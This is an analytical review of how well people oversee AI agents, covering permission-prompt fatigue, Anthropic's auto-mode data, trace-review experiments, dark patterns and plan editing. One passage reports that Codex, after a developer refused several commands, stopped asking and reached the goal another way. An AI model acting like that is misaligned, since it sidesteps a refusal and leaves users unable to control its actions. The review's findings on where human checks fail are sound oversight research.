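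Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied alerts shown to 112 primary-care clinicians. Acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. But clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. This suggests that repeated, uninformative alerts reduce responsiveness more than the passage of time does.

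Browser warnings and drug alerts appear because software has detected a sign of danger, whereas many permission prompts appear just because an agent is about to run a command. The share of prompts that matter is therefore probably lower than the share of warnings that do, which gives people even more practice at clicking "approve" without consequences.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

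In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which automatically checks each action, the default for many Claude Code users. It published its evidence, including an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A research company recruited the testers for a coding study in an environment it had set up. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

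Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. In the table combining these results, the totals and the two cells where only the tester or only the check blocked the command come from Anthropic, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
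| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If these testers had reviewed every command the check allowed, they would therefore have caught just six more dangerous ones.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't report assigning session lengths at random, so people who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers in each group, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

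Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the misses. Even early in the session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. If all testers had done as well as the early group, about 179 would have blocked the command instead of 143. Many testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or had little reason to care.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. They may also have assumed that a test environment was safe, and they had tasks to finish. A developer whose customer database is at risk would probably read more carefully. However, people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The true rate in everyday work could be much higher than 13.6%, but even at three times that rate, most dangerous commands would still get through.

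Anthropic sells Claude Code and used this experiment to justify a change to it. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was or whether the choice of commands favoured the automatic check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation, in which the check missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

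Anthropic gives no equivalent false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. They may have read the prompts without recognising the danger, or not read them at all. If testers, like the imaginary overseer described earlier, catch 80% of dangerous commands when they read the prompts, a catch rate of 13.6% means they read only about one prompt in six.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages don't measure how common such harm is in ordinary sessions, since Anthropic examined only flagged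 ones.

### What an approval rate cannot show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and sees this as a sign that many users click by reflex. But most commands are harmless, so a careful user should also approve nearly all prompts. The table shows four imaginary users who each see 10,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous.

| User | Prompts rejected | Approval rate | Dangerous commands approved |
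|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the ten dangerous commands | 10 | 99.9% | 0 |
| Rejects all ten and 290 harmless ones | 300 | 97% | 0 |
| Catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones and rejects 3% overall | 300 | 97% | 8.6 |
| Rejects 3% of prompts at random | 300 | 97% | 9.7 |

The best of these users has the highest approval rate. The other three share a lower rate but get very different results. The user in the third row rejects 300 prompts and still stops only one or two of the ten dangerous commands. This row combines the testers' catch rate with ordinary users' rejection rate, so it is an illustration, not an estimate for Claude Code.

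Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This shows that they are willing to say no, and Anthropic takes it as evidence that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan explains what the agent intends to do in a form that users can compare with their own goals. But the higher rejection rate could also reflect more disagreement, because a plan contains many decisions, any of which the user might want to change. The developer with three agents might reject a plan because it uses the wrong colour, yet find nothing wrong with any of the commands that follow.

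The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produce a prompt because the user has already allowed them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

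62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of these users probably worked in isolated environments where an agent could do little damage, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

Standing permissions usually last longer than the reason for granting them. A developer might allow all Python commands while an agent runs harmless tests, and the same rule could later let it delete files. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" expands what the agent is permitted to do, and that nothing in current systems reliably reverses the expansion.

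### Complacency or a better strategy?

Users who stop approving individual actions may still oversee the agent in a different way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence of this. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

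A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for someone to watch all of it. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Few people are likely to watch an agent continuously for that long.

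Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This may well be true of some of them, but the figures have other explanations. A user who approves each action can stop the agent at a prompt and has less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If their turns last longer, they have more time to interrupt each one and could interrupt more often per turn but less often per minute. People who had bad experiences may have given up before reaching 750 sessions.

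Claude itself sorted the interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases, users wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing damage was not a common reason, although some corrections may have prevented it. The increase in interruptions is therefore better evidence that experienced users follow the agent's progress than that they catch its dangerous actions.

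On Anthropic's public API, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but a complex task may give the agent more opportunities to make a serious mistake.

Whether giving up prompts is complacent depends on what they achieve, as Moray and Inagaki argued about monitoring in general. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and would take five hours to repair. If the user catches 13.6% of harmful actions, a prompt saves on average

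0.001 × 0.136 × 300 minutes ≈ 0.04 minutes

Each prompt saves about 2.4 seconds, which is less than many prompts take to deal with, so a user who would only glance at them loses little by switching them off. But if the repair would take 100 hours, each prompt saves about 49 seconds even at this low catch rate, and the prompts are worth keeping.

Interrupting an agent also can't undo a sent email or a leaked password. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions on its public interface were irreversible. A sensible strategy would let most reversible actions run without approval and keep the prompts for irreversible ones. Running without any manual approval removes the prompts for both, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how many experienced users have made this distinction.

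### Prompts that people cannot judge

People can examine actions more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven of them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's instructions. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

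Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive actions and only 5.9% of the necessary ones, so they could often tell the two apart. The plain descriptions may have helped, but the task was also easier because more than a third of the actions were excessive and 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue.

Some approvals in this experiment may also have been reasonable choices. Of the participants who decided on each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Someone who approves an unrequested phone call may want it, unlike a developer who approves deleting a database by mistake.

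Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful. A model approved eight of the actions for the second group, leaving people only ten to review, but they approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the first group. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up, and they then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw.

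The third group may have felt safer because they had set the rules themselves, but the experiment did not test this. Recruitment could also explain part of the difference, since Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so this feeling was a poor guide to how much they had prevented.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software professionals about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people interviewed for the study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports from volunteers, who may remember their careful decisions better than their automatic ones.

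Many of them try to save their attention for risky requests. Over three quarters said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. This is sensible if the prompt reveals the risk, but it often doesn't. An agent can delete a file with a line of Python inside a longer script instead of an obvious command, and someone skimming for the word "delete" would miss it. They would also miss malicious code in one of a program's components, which can run when the agent builds the program and could then copy the user's passwords.

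Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could lead to this. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approving each one, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effects clear (some reports involved both). Faults in the model or the harness contributed more often. The reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because a user who reads a prompt and prevents an accident has little reason to report it. They do show that uninformative prompts can cause harm, either because users approve commands they don't understand or because they get so tired of the requests that they switch them off.

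Even a careful refusal may not prevent the effect a person wanted to avoid. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and continued the task another way. A user may want an agent to look for alternatives, but this developer had rejected only particular commands, could not rule out every other way to produce the same effect, and could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

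## Can people find an agent's mistakes by watching it or reviewing its work?

An overseer who no longer approves each action can still watch the agent work or review the result afterward. Both usually mean reading the agent's trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a Microsoft Research project, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors by reading traces. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who had used AI agents before.

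### Errors in a full trace

The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft web agent. Its screen lists the plan and every action beside the agent's browser. In the first study, participants gave it three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser or try again.

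Of the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

Most participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. That approach can expose an absurd price but not a plausible guess. One participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and trusted it anyway. Reading more carefully would not always have helped. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two.

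Whether some of these were failures depends on what counts as an error. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing from the list but thought five out of six was good enough. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted to handle this in different ways. The study didn't compare displays, so it cannot show how many errors people would have caught with a better display.

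### Three shorter versions of the trace

In the second study, participants reviewed finished tasks using three kinds of summary, with the full trace still available. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation summary explained the answer in a short paragraph, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a right answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would not bring guests. Each participant judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each kind of summary.

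| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, and each summary came with its own tasks, so the specification may have had the easier errors.

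Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order, but not that it misread a number on one of them. The specification draws attention to whether the answer meets the request, but its users took longer, and they went back to the full trace more often because they lost track of what the agent had done.

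### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement opened the text and screenshot that supported it, and a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

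The results use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = (average with new interface − average with ordinary trace) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, when people missed an error, their confidence in their judgment averaged 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by a standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85, a large effect. The 95% confidence interval in the table is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

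| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few participants, the true effect on accuracy could be anything from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. Both intervals for time include zero, so the new interface may not have made people faster. Only the interval for the rise in confidence excludes zero, and only barely. The last two rows also treat each judgment as if it came from a different person, although most people contributed several, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

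Based on the published averages, people missed 11 of 24 errors with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people rejected none of the correct answers, whereas they rejected two with the ordinary trace.

The higher confidence seems to matter because users who double-check only the answers they feel unsure about would get less warning of mistakes. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were more confident on average when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the new interface, their average confidence was almost the same whether the answer was right (4.71) or wrong (4.82).

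The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Similarly, most developers did not find the agents' output easier to verify with ParallelPilot's dashboard.

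The new interface might have shown a larger benefit in everyday use, where few people would redo the agent's task themselves. Participants in the study could browse the web freely, and many did redo the task, which would work equally well with either display.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

An overseer who watches an agent work has a chance to stop a mistake before it takes effect. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. One example is a pre-ticked box that lets a shop share the customer's data.

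The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, or skip the rest of it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns.

Tang and colleagues' table of results shows that when people supervised the agent, they avoided dark patterns more often in ten of the 16 tasks and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided the dark pattern either way. The paper's text, however, says that avoidance improved in 14 tasks. Averaged over all 16, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. It rose from 33% to 80% for the ticked box, but fell from 40% to 25% for a page that misleadingly asked people to register an account. Only about 11 people did each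 task in each condition, so one person could change a result by about nine percentage points.

Part of the improvement was due to the agent. In earlier tests without an overseer, Operator avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In those five, where the person's decision mattered most, overseers avoided 54% of the tricks on average, compared with 33% for people working alone.

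Overseers also did well because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Ending the task counted as avoiding the trick even if they had not recognised it. Stopping was easy in the experiment because nobody needed the purchase. Someone who wanted the purchase would have to do the task again or accept the risk.

People seemed to notice less of the page while supervising an agent. They reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The difference in percentages is small, however, and the agent may have led people past some of the dark patterns.

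Supervising was demanding in other ways too. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its browser, and sometimes missing its actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. These accounts make a higher cognitive load likely, but Tang and colleagues did not measure it with a workload questionnaire or a second task.

### Does helping to plan make people more critical?

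An overseer could also get involved before the agent acts. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single actions, which may mean they examine plans more closely. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in planning teaches people when to trust an agent.

The analysis covered 248 of the people recruited online to do six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than 2026 models. It gave everyone the same six plans, three good and three flawed. One group could edit the plan, another could correct the agent's actions one at a time, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Everyone then said whether they trusted the plan to give the right outcome.

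Participants scored 1 for trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. The average was about 0.50 in all four groups. Half of the original plans were good, so a person who trusted every plan would also have scored 0.50, and this is roughly what people did. They scored between 0.75 and 0.97 on good plans, but only between 0.03 and 0.27 on flawed ones. Editing the plans did not make people more suspicious of them.

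Editing also made the plans slightly worse on average, because people damaged good plans more than they improved flawed ones. The original plan for setting an alarm was perfect. The task succeeded about 92% of the time when people couldn't edit the plan, and about 78% of the time when they could. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into a step that could carry out only one. Nobody succeeded without editing, and only 10% to 13% succeeded with it.

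Correcting single actions clearly helped in one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose from about 5% to about 22% when people could correct the agent, but more than three quarters of them still ended up with a wrong result.

On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, people who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who could correct actions reported more effort. They were also less confident than people who left everything to the agent, and no better at telling good plans from flawed ones.

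Planning with current agents may work better than the experiment suggests. The flaw in the currency plan was putting the two transactions together, which broke a formatting rule participants had just learned in a tutorial but would seem sensible to most people. Participants also had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A developer planning a feature knows the project and has to live with the outcome. Still, the results show that an "edit plan" button is not enough to make people examine a plan critically.

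### The shortcuts that developers take

Experienced developers also put a lot of trust in plans, according to interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The 17 developers rarely watched their agents in real time, probably because they usually gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. They did most of their checking afterwards and had found ways to avoid reading everything.

An agent can carry out a good plan badly, but some developers took a shortcut and assumed that if the plan looked right, the work was right too. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." In the experiment by He and colleagues, about a third of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan produced a wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents probably make these mistakes much less often, but people still can't tell from a sound plan whether the agent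 followed it.

Another shortcut was to accept passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are quick to run and don't depend on a reviewer's attention, but they check only what somebody thought to test. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. For example, if a shop wants discounts to apply before tax but the agent assumes they apply afterwards, the agent's tests will confirm the wrong total. Several developers were aware of the problem. One argued that people must take full responsibility for the tests, and that if the tests were good enough, nobody would need to look at the code.

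Developers also skimmed by glancing over function names, reading the agent's summary, or asking it to diagram how the changed code fitted together. A diagram can reveal a missing component but, like the flowchart in the Microsoft study, it shows little about mistakes inside each component.

One developer trusted agents enough to release a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and two agents that rely on the same outdated documentation may give the same wrong answer.

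Developers used these shortcuts only for some work. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. Most of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, and interviews cannot measure how many errors these habits let through. Still, it makes sense to check more carefully where a mistake would do more damage.

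### When a check costs more than it saves

Skipping a check can be a reasonable decision for the user. Suppose that an agent's answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that an error the user misses will cost them 60 minutes. Skipping the check then costs, on average,

0.05 × 60 minutes = 3 minutes

If the check takes four minutes, the user loses a minute by making it, even if it catches every error.

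In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants spent about four minutes on each answer and caught 13 of the 24 errors (54%) with each interface. At that rate, a four-minute check saves only 1.6 minutes on average. It would save as much time as it takes only if an error wasted about two and a half hours of the user's time.

The same calculation partly justifies relying on tests. If tests catch 70% of errors and never reject correct code, the chance that code contains an error falls from 5% to about 1.6% once it passes them. The expected time lost by not checking further falls to just under a minute.

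The answer changes when the error harms other people. The table shows the average time saved by a check that catches every error, before subtracting the four minutes the check takes.

| Who loses an hour if the error gets through | Saving for the user | Saving for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Ten colleagues, but not the user | 0 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The user and ten colleagues | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |

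In the last two cases the company should want the check, even though the user loses time by making it. Even if the check caught only 54% of errors, it would save about 16 or 18 minutes in total. Examples are a developer whose faulty change stops ten colleagues from working and an office worker who sends customers a wrong price list. Checking is often not in such people's own interest, so telling them that it is will not persuade them.

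The example leaves out some reasons to check. A user who never checks cannot know whether the chance of an error is 5% or 20%, and may also be held responsible for mistakes that harm others.

### Is the pair better than the agent alone?

Even when an overseer checks an agent's work, the result may be no better than if the agent had worked alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human–AI pairs did no better than whichever of the two performed better alone.

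A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone but still better than the person alone. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 70% of cases, an AI alone in 90%, and the doctor using the AI in 85%. The pair is less accurate than the AI, but using the AI has raised the doctor's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues misdescribe the meta-analysis as finding that pairs do worse than either the person or the AI alone, which would mean that people do worse with the AI than without it.

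When an agent is better at a task than its overseer, the overseer can make the work worse by overriding right decisions more often than wrong ones. The people who edited the perfect plan for the alarm did something like this. But average accuracy doesn't fully measure an overseer's value. An overseer who slows routine work and makes it slightly worse may still be worth having if they prevent the deletion of a customer database.

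The experiments came before today's agents, and many gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis. In studies that told people how their decisions had turned out, human–AI pairs did somewhat better relative to the better of the human or AI alone. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not.

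These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the differences. They fit the Microsoft experiment, in which a fuller explanation of the agent's work made people more confident when they missed errors. If feedback makes explanations useful, overseers need to find out which of the answers they accepted were wrong, and they cannot learn that from a trace.

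## Is it less effort to state a goal than to operate the controls?

People put up with checking an agent's work because they expect to save effort elsewhere, mainly by not doing each step themselves. Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* (2026) gives the example of booking a flight. On an ordinary travel website, this takes ten steps, ending with a three-page checkout that tries to sell the traveller a rental car and insurance. With an intent-based interface, the traveller asks for a non-stop flight to Chicago next weekend that costs under $300 and arrives before 5 p.m., and receives a single option to act on. The article is advocacy, and its count of clicks leaves out the effort of wording the request and judging the answer.

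### From commands to stated outcomes

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen described this change in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023), which divides the history of computing into three kinds of interface. From about 1945, users of batch processing handed in all their instructions at once, often on punched cards, and typically collected the results the next morning. One small mistake could make all the output useless. From about 1964, users could give one command at a time and see its effect before choosing the next, which is still how menus and buttons work. Nielsen calls the third kind "intent-based outcome specification".

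Nielsen's example is a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on a planet with two red moons. An illustrator using Photoshop in 2021 would have needed hundreds of commands, while an image generator produced four versions in seconds. He didn't like the space suits, though, and the tools of the time gave users little help with gradual changes. He also warned that people who don't know how a system did something may find the result harder to correct.

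In a long agent run, as in batch processing, the user has to commit to the instructions before seeing any results. Someone who gives one command at a time can start with a vague goal and work out what they want along the way. Nielsen therefore expected future interfaces to combine stated goals with buttons and commands. In a later essay, Nielsen describes the user's new role as supervisor rather than operator.

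### The two gaps

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, attribute the effort of using a machine to two gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the commands the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know to tell whether they have reached their goal. For example, a traveller who wants to be in Chicago for dinner has to turn that wish into airports, dates and filters, then work out which of the listed flights would arrive in time.

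*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that stating a goal to a language model narrows the gulf of execution but may widen the gulf of evaluation. The same request can produce different outputs, which makes them harder to interpret and judge. For example, a traveller who asks an agent for flights has to find out why one is on the list, which they would already know if they had set the filters themselves.

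### The argument in 1997

Computer scientists were arguing about this trade-off in the 1990s. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect immediately and can undo it. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab built software agents that learned a user's interests and acted on them. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Shneiderman and Maes debated which approach should guide interface design.

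Shneiderman wanted users to understand the display, predict what the system would do and take responsibility for the result. He showed a chart that plotted the ages of 4,700 young offenders against how long they had waited for a decision on treatment. Some of the points formed unexpected lines, which his team first took for a bug. The lines turned out to be groups of people arrested in drug raids in one county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a chart.

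Maes replied that people had more and more to keep track of and had to delegate when they were overloaded. She wouldn't repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods, and a user could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and hold out until the end of two months. She was happy to give up control of the details as long as users could understand the agent and take control back. But she had concentrated on tasks in which mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting web pages, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right.

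Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes saw agents as an addition to good visual interfaces, and Shneiderman accepted hidden automation if users could still predict the results. He also asked agent promoters to show users what was happening so that users could supervise it. He complained that the organisers of an agents conference had refused to include supervision as a topic.

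Later evidence counts against some of what each of them said. Shneiderman considered natural-language interfaces a failure because several commercial products had disappeared, but the wide use of chatbots and coding agents has since proved him wrong. He also said that people who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, but many users seem more inclined to let AI agents continue, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved 86% of the dangerous commands. His point about what people notice has held up better, since some people who watched a web agent shop looked only at the product it had chosen.

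Maes was right that people would want to delegate, but delegation hasn't always relieved their overload. At the technology company that Ye observed, employees filled the time they saved with more work. Maes also accepted that people who never repair cars won't learn how, and saw no problem with that if a mechanic was available. A car owner can usually check a repair by driving the car, but developers often have no test that simple for an agent's code. To check it, they often need knowledge that delegation may keep them from gaining, as the junior developers' quiz scores suggest. Maes's restriction of delegation to tasks where mistakes do little harm has held up best, since people now let agents run commands that could delete a database.

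### What it takes to state a goal

In Norman's model of how people use a machine, a person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out the actions and carries them out, then perceives, interprets and evaluates the result. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that interface designers mostly assumed that the user had already formed an intention. Someone who clicks the "bold" button has already decided to make a word bold, but someone facing an empty text box may have only a vague goal and has to develop it into a request that the model can fulfil.

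Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between having a goal and writing a prompt that achieves it the gulf of envisioning, and divide it into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing what the system can do, and therefore what to ask for. A travel website displays its functions as fields and buttons, but a text box doesn't show whether an agent can reserve a seat or use loyalty points. The instruction gap is not knowing how to put the request. "Write a toast for Taylor" leaves out that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, likes golf and would enjoy a joke. The intentionality gap is not knowing what output to expect, which makes it hard to decide whether the result is good enough.

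Users also have to judge their own understanding. If the result is poor, they must decide whether they worded the request badly, asked for something impossible, or the agent made a mistake. Rewording helps only in the first case. If the result looks good, they must decide how far to trust their own check. Participants in the Microsoft study were sometimes just as confident when they had missed an error.

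This account of the three gaps is a theory based on earlier chatbots, and newer models probably need less careful wording. Nielsen's 2023 guess that half the people in rich countries couldn't write well enough to get good results may therefore be out of date. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge that requires both better interfaces and models that understand their users better.

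A better model can make up for clumsy wording, but it can't infer a preference that the user hasn't formed yet. Nielsen, in *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, describes a prompt as a rough first attempt to express what someone wants. It usually leaves out their tolerance for risk, the compromises they would accept and how they will judge success. People often discover these things when they see a proposal, which may be one reason Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans.

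People can fill in what their first request left out by correcting the output over further rounds. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that this can become an inefficient guessing game when the output is long, and that people tend to fixate on the first examples they see. For example, a traveller shown one reasonable flight may never ask about the others.

### What a flight request leaves open

Nielsen points out in *Intent by Discovery* that "Plan my Chicago trip" leaves out the budget, which meetings are fixed and whether the agent may buy tickets. Smashing Magazine's request is much more precise, but an agent would still have to settle the questions in this table, which gives one possible answer to each.

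| Question the request leaves open | What the agent might decide | How the traveller could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which weekend is "next weekend"? | The coming one | Read the date |
| Which Chicago airport? | Midway, because it is cheaper | Read the airport's name |
| Does $300 have to cover the return flight? | No, so it finds a one-way ticket | Read the itinerary |
| Does $300 have to include a suitcase? | No | Read the baggage rules, or pay at the airport |
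| Might the traveller's plans change? | No, so it picks a fare without refunds | Read the fare conditions, or try to cancel |
| Which websites should it search? | Two large ones | Read the trace |
| Is $300 a strict limit? | Yes, so it leaves out a much better flight for $305 | Read the trace, or search again |
| May it buy the ticket? | Yes | Read the receipt |

The traveller can check the date, airport and itinerary in seconds. The baggage rules and fare conditions take longer to read, and someone who has never paid extra for a suitcase may not think to check them. The option on the screen doesn't show the $305 flight or the websites the agent didn't search. To be sure of having the best flight, the traveller would have to search again and repeat most of the ten steps.

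A travel website also makes choices the traveller doesn't see, such as which airlines to include and which flights to list first. But its form has fields for the dates, the airports and the return flight, which remind the traveller of decisions they might otherwise forget. Seeing the list of flights may also change their mind. If a flight that arrives at 6 p.m. costs $120 less, they may decide that arriving by 5 p.m. wasn't so important. An agent that treats 5 p.m. as a strict limit would never show them that flight.

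The agent could ask about each point before it starts, but eight questions in a row would recreate the website's form with only one field visible at a time. It could ask fewer questions if it already knew the traveller's habits, as Maes's agents were meant to. The traveller would then have to notice when a habit no longer applied, for example on the first trip with a child.

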